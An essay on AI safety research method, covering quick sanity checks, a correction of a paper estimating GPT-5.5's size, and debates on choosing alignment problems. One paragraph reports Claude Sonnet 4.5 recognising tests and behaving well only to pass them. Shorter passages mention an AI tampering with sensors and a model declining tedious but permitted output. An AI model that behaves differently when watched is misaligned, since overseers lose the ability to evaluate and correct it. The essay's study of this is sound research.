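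Many early tests use data the researcher already has. Suppose someone believes that weaker language models get caught doing secret side tasks because they mention the task in their output. They can count how often phrases such as "hidden task" appear, and compare how often the models get caught with and without them. If models that never use such phrases get caught just as often, they are being caught for some other reason. For AI agents, Chan would check how many times the model tried to use its tools and how many of those attempts worked, because he has seen many setups where the software around the model was broken. He would also check the length of the model's reasoning, because he worked on a project where someone had accidentally left reasoning off.

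Reading a typical example can change how researchers interpret a score. Language models sometimes get zero on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, when researchers ask for every move with ten disks. A model that gets zero may still know how to solve the puzzle. In a response that Chan read, Claude Opus 4 showed that it knew the algorithm but declined to write out the moves, calling the job "extremely tedious and error prone".

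Working through a small case can also expose errors in code and theory. Chan, who taught an introductory AI course, thinks his students would have caught about half the bugs they brought him by stepping through a search algorithm on a graph of four nodes. Someone who claims that a new measure is a true distance can check on three points whether it is the same in both directions. For example, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 90% of the time is 0.51 in one direction and 0.37 in the other, so it is not a true distance.

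Chan cautions that the checks have to stay quick. Spending half an hour getting another AI to grade every output is premature if searching for a phrase would catch most of the problems. A researcher who plans a five-minute check and is still building a data pipeline three hours later has gone too far. Chan also asks researchers to publish their data and examples from it, so readers can run their own checks.

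### A model with 9.7 trillion parameters

Chan soon did this with someone else's paper. Bojie Li, chief scientist at the AI assistant startup Pine AI, was the sole author of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimated the undisclosed sizes of AI models. The first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread on Twitter.

Li's idea was that a model can't work out an obscure fact, such as the founding year of a small museum, and has to store it. Storage takes parameters, so the number of obscure facts a model knows should indicate its size. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty and gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, with half marks for some partial answers. A model's score A was the average over the tiers. Li fitted a line to 89 open models of known size, with N in billions of parameters:

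A = 0.147 log₁₀ N + 0.132

Solving for N gives an estimate of a closed model's size from its score. The estimate is very sensitive to the slope. With a slope of 0.147, a score 0.044 higher doubles the estimated size.

In May 2026 Ben Sturgeon and Chan reproduced the results with Li's code and found two faults that mattered. Li had written that a tier's score could fall below zero, but the code rounded negative scores up to zero. Small models guess a lot on hard questions, so this mostly helped them. For example, a model that got 10% of a tier right and 70% wrong should have scored −0.6 on it but received 0. Raising the small models' scores flattened the line, and on a flatter line a high score corresponds to a much larger size. Without the rounding, the slope was about 0.28.

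Sturgeon and Chan also found faults in the questions, flagging 131 of them (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong. These included a quarter of the questions about computer scientists, because other researchers had the same names. One of the wrong answers was for the highest peak in Bangladesh, where newer surveys point to a different mountain.

Correcting both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Sturgeon and Chan took the change as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices to give a reliable number, and they didn't present 1.5 trillion as the true size. Li also found that newer open models don't answer more questions about obscure facts correctly than older ones of the same size, and this finding held up in all their tests.

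Each of them spent 8 to 10 hours on the work, with AI tools writing most of the code. They guessed that it would have taken about twice as long with the previous generation of tools. They spent much of the time checking. Chan's account once ran out of credit during a run, and Li's code recorded the failed requests as refusals to answer. Chan noticed only because GPT-4o mini seemed to refuse every question from the fourth tier on.

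Li replied that an AI agent and Claude Code had produced the paper, code, questions and website in about four days, as a test of the agent, and that nobody had reviewed any of it before he posted it. He said he had known it was premature and agreed that he should have reported a range. Removing the rounding alone cut one estimate for GPT-5.5 from 8.8 trillion to 1.9 trillion, and Li listed other defensible combinations of settings that gave estimates as high as 10.4 trillion. Refitting the line with one setting changed is the sort of sanity check Chan recommends, and it would have exposed the problem before the paper went out.

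One reader objected to the correction, arguing that any scoring formula is arbitrary and that removing the rounding made the line much worse at predicting the known sizes of open models. The share of variation it explained (R²) fell from 0.917 to 0.815. The objection is fair, because a mismatch between Li's text and code doesn't show which of the two was better. But a better fit to open models isn't enough to show that a formula is better. Sturgeon and Chan had tried a penalty of 0.25 for wrong answers, which fitted the open models even better than Li's original scoring (R² of 0.925) but gave sizes for closed models that seemed to them much too low.

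By July Li had revised the paper and thanked them in it. The new version drops the penalty for wrong answers, so no tier can score below zero and the rounding makes no difference. It also removes 89 faulty questions. Li now estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because very few of the open models used to fit the line have a trillion parameters or more, and the estimate extends the line well beyond them.

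## When a quick test is not enough

A researcher who tests an idea early still has to explain the result. In 2023 Chan listed failing to do this as one of his two mistakes but wrote little about it. He returned to it in April 2026, in another post about the advice he gives junior collaborators, whom he tells to ask why one more time.

Chan describes empirical research as a loop. The researcher thinks of several explanations for something, works out what each predicts, and checks the predictions against data. Some data will fit none of the explanations, and these anomalies suggest new explanations to test. For example, the researcher who thought that larger batches raise accuracy by averaging out noise expected a lower learning rate to help too. If it doesn't, the researcher needs a better explanation and a way to test it.

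Chan judges how many times someone has gone through the loop by how many successive "why" questions they can answer. The first is why the result occurred, and the second is about the explanation itself. For example, if longer written reasoning makes a model easier to monitor, why does length have that effect? If people grew attached to GPT-4o because it flattered them, why haven't they grown as attached to other flattering models? Almost everyone Chan has worked with could answer the first question, but the second often exposed gaps. He therefore suggests going exactly one step further than usual, which generally means two levels of questions for a blog post and three for the central idea of a paper that the researcher hopes to build on.

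Researchers sometimes have to ask why more than once, as Anthropic did when testing its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well to pass them. Anthropic researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%. But interfering with a model's internals might itself cause bad behaviour, so they also had to ask why the rate rose.

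Chan warns that the questions multiply. If a result raises three questions and each answer raises three more, there are 39 questions by the third level. A researcher who tries to answer them all will never publish anything. Repeated questions can also make a new collaborator feel that the researcher doesn't trust them, so Chan recommends explaining the reason for asking. Some questions concern irrelevant details. Chan has no great advice for spotting these, but he suggests starting with questions where a surprising answer would change the main conclusion.

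The 2026 advice corrects the 2023 advice without reversing it, since answering a second "why" often takes another quick experiment. Chan also wrote the 2023 post for newcomers who had plans but no results, and the 2026 post for researchers who already had results and a first explanation for them.

### Problems that give feedback

A deeper objection is that people who value early feedback may choose problems because they give feedback. John Wentworth, whose essay on idea scarcity Chan had drawn on, made an argument of this kind in December 2024 in *The Field of AI Alignment*. It opens with the old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park and looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth thinks most AI safety researchers do the same. His argument runs roughly as follows:

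1. Some problems are likely bottlenecks to humanity surviving advanced AI, and they are very hard.
2. Researchers and funders can easily see whether a project is making progress on something, but can hardly measure whether it helps with a bottleneck.
3. People who see progress carry on and keep their funding, while people who see none give up or lose it.
4. Most of the field therefore ends up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

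He illustrates this with two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces some toy results. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any likely bottleneck, but Bob has results to show, so he stays and his funders keep paying him.

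Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation. A third newcomer, Carol, starts on Alice's problem and notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies the switch, for instance by telling herself that the easier version is useful progress. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with about as much technical knowledge as a physics postdoc, because he thinks they can see ways to approach the hard problems and so won't retreat to easier ones.

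The post is about the field and doesn't mention Chan's essay, but Bob does much of what Chan advises. He starts with a toy problem, gets concrete results and stays motivated. In the same month, Chan added motivation to his reasons for testing early, while Wentworth described how this kind of motivation can keep someone working on a problem that doesn't matter.

The argument from visible progress to a field full of easy problems is plausible, but it doesn't show that the easy problems are the wrong ones. Wentworth acknowledges that he assumes they are, and he refers readers to earlier posts for the arguments.

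Leo Gao disputed it in the comments with an analogy to early language models. Some older language and vision researchers had insisted that neural networks learned only the surface of language, so scaling them up was not progress towards intelligence. That view became harder to defend as the models improved. Gao recalled that many academics disliked GPT-2 and almost nobody noticed an early paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size. When GPT-2 came out, nobody could tell whether it was a first step towards general intelligence or an amusement. Gao thought interpretability might be at the same stage.

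Wentworth replied that every field produces a lot of poor work, but his complaint was that in alignment the poor work spreads best. He also asked whether a piece of work would still be relevant once other people had solved the rest of the problem, and thought most work on current models would not be. He made an exception for interpretability, which he thought could plausibly reach the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expected it to have.

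Later reviewers of *The Field of AI Alignment* were just as divided. One called the post "anti-helpful on net", said it was wrong about the technical background of MATS trainees, and argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritization of problems people can solve. Another found the account of flinching insightful and agreed that the field's way of recruiting people is a problem, but thought that people with good research taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem.

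A rough calculation shows where they disagree. Suppose solving a hard problem is worth 100 on some scale and a year's work has a 1% chance of solving it, while an easier problem is worth 5 and has a 50% chance. The expected values are 1 and 2.5, so the easier problem is the better choice. If the easier problem is worth only 0.5, its expected value falls to 0.25 and the hard problem is better. An early experiment can improve the estimates of 1% and 50%, but it usually can't show whether the easier problem is worth 5 or 0.5.

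How soon to test an idea is therefore a separate question from which problem to work on, and Chan's essay is about the first. Alice's example shows how people can confuse the two. She learned within months that her approach wasn't working, which is what an early test is for. But a lack of progress on a problem doesn't show that it is unimportant, and she could have looked for another approach to the same problem.

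### Feedback on hard problems

Separating the questions doesn't help a researcher whose problem allows no obvious experiment. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025), thinks the most important problems are of this kind. They concern questions such as what values are, and are hard to explain to funders or possible collaborators. In his view, researchers who discuss only "nice, empirical, mathematical things" will keep working on problems that are easy to study instead of the most important ones.

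His substitute for experiments is a game called Builder/Breaker, in which the researcher proposes a complete design for a safe and useful AI, then tries to find the fundamental reason it can't work. He advises beginners to break about five proposals, and to return to the game later with their own proposals and others from the literature. He also advises them to question their key assumptions early and often, because a wrong assumption keeps them from seeing a whole area of research for as long as they hold it.

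Like Chan, TsviBT wants researchers to find their errors early, but he relies on argument to expose them. This mostly wouldn't count as touching reality by Chan's definition, since it involves neither an experiment nor a new theorem. An argument against a proposal can be decisive, but it can also be wrong, and the researcher may have no independent way to tell. TsviBT gives no evidence for his advice, which he bases on about a decade spent on the problem and some mentoring whose success he can't judge.

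In the comments, TsviBT compared alignment to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. He likened most current work to drawing better sketches of the moon with the naked eye, and some interpretability work to grinding stones, which might eventually lead to telescopes. Someone sketching the moon can check each drawing against the sky the same night and steadily improve, without getting any closer to building a rocket. But TsviBT also thinks research that makes AI's risks easier to understand may matter more now than alignment research itself, because it could help slow AI development.

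Working without feedback is also risky. A commenter on Wentworth's post noted that theorists have few reliable signs that their mathematics will turn out useful, and quoted the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy's view that people reason badly over long abstract chains without regular contact with reality. Another reader, commenting separately on the skills that the hard problems need, stressed a willingness to remain confused and noted that Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. But a funder can't easily tell whether someone with no results for five years will eventually succeed as they did.

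Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tries to get feedback on distant goals by using substitutes. A researcher picks an important intermediate goal, which the team calls a North Star, and then a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and tracks progress towards that goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends asking whether success on the task would make the researcher believe they had made progress towards the goal. For open-ended exploration, the team sets a limit of about two weeks and then looks for a task that could check its findings.

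The team learned this partly from its own work on sparse autoencoders. These networks re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that people can understand each feature. For much of 2024, the team measured how accurately the features reproduced the original activity. It found designs that improved this score, but couldn't say what the improvement implied about the method's usefulness. It learned far more from testing a prediction that detectors built from the features would work better on unfamiliar data, and finding that they mostly didn't. The features did help researchers discover unexpected things inside models, but the team decided that this didn't justify so much of the field's effort and moved most of its own effort to other work.

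The team had plenty of quick, concrete feedback during the earlier phase, so early feedback isn't enough if the measurement has little to do with the question. Proxy tasks can fail in the same way. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" may score perfectly on a benchmark but miss real deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy could differ from the goal, and to wait for more capable models when current ones allow only very poor proxies.

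Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, doubts that researchers should choose work by tracing how it would affect the world. Commenting on Nanda's post, he argued that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted what their theories would change. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from the more incremental work Ngo was criticising. Ngo then added that pragmatic interpretability was more principled than much of the work he had in mind, but he and Shah still disagreed about how reliably incremental work reduces risk.

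Ngo developed the criticism in *What just happened?* (2026). He argues that safety researchers found it too easy to justify whatever they wanted to do, because nearly anything helps in some possible future. One of his examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. Its supporters argued that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers joined because they cared about alignment. Much of its code and techniques went into ChatGPT, whose launch brought many billions of dollars into AI development. Ngo recommends research that would reward deep investigation over work that only seems useful at the margin.

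His account is contested. Paul Christiano, who led early work on training language models from human ratings, has argued that the technique mattered little to ChatGPT's effect, though Ngo finds this unconvincing. Either way, the example counts against treating experimental success as a sign of a well-chosen project. The researchers built working systems, and their experiments could show whether the methods worked but not whether working methods would be good for the world.

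### How the advice aged

Chan reviewed his own post in December 2024. He stood by its core idea and thought its suggestions were still pretty good, but he would no longer actively recommend it, because the field had changed and other people had published the same advice.

When Chan wrote the post, ChatGPT was a month old and GPT-4 was more than two months from release. People expected advanced AI to arrive later and thought about safety in more conceptual terms. By the end of 2024, researchers could study many of those conceptual questions by experiment. Testing models for dangerous abilities had also become a major area of research in 2023, and someone could begin a test by pasting a prompt into a chatbot. Chan's other explanation was that Anthropic had become the central employer for safety researchers, and junior applicants knew they had to show they could produce machine learning results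 quickly.

Chan's essay came 135th in LessWrong's review of posts from 2023, and his companion post on evaluating new researchers came 122nd.

The shift that made Chan's advice less necessary may also have made Wentworth's objection more pressing, though Chan doesn't draw that conclusion. If the main employer selects for quick results, as in Chan's account of hiring, newcomers have a strong reason to choose problems that yield them.

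### When AI agents run the experiments

AI agents can now code and run many experiments. Chan wrote the essay in 2023, before they could do this, so readers have to infer how the advice applies to agents.

Quicker tests should make early testing worthwhile for more people. In the earlier example of a 12-week project, a one-week test saved an experienced researcher only 0.6 weeks on average, less time than it took to run. If an agent does most of the work and the test takes only half a day of the researcher's time, or 0.1 weeks, it becomes worth running. But if agents also cut the whole project to 1.2 weeks, the test saves only 0.06 weeks and again takes longer than it saves. Whether agents make early testing more worthwhile therefore depends on how much they speed up the test compared with the rest of the project.

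Agents may also give researchers who want results even more reason to choose problems that are easy to measure. An agent can try many variants of an experiment unattended when there is a score to improve, but not so easily when a person has to judge each result. Ngo has a different worry about automating alignment research. He expects it to accelerate AI development far more than its supporters think, because it requires skills so similar to those for making models more capable.

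Quick experiments also make it easier to publish a result that nobody has tried to explain. The AI-written estimate of GPT-5.5's size was published before anyone had reviewed it, and changing one scoring rule altered the estimate several-fold. A researcher who hands an experiment to an agent may get an answer much sooner, but still has to ask the second "why" before relying on it.
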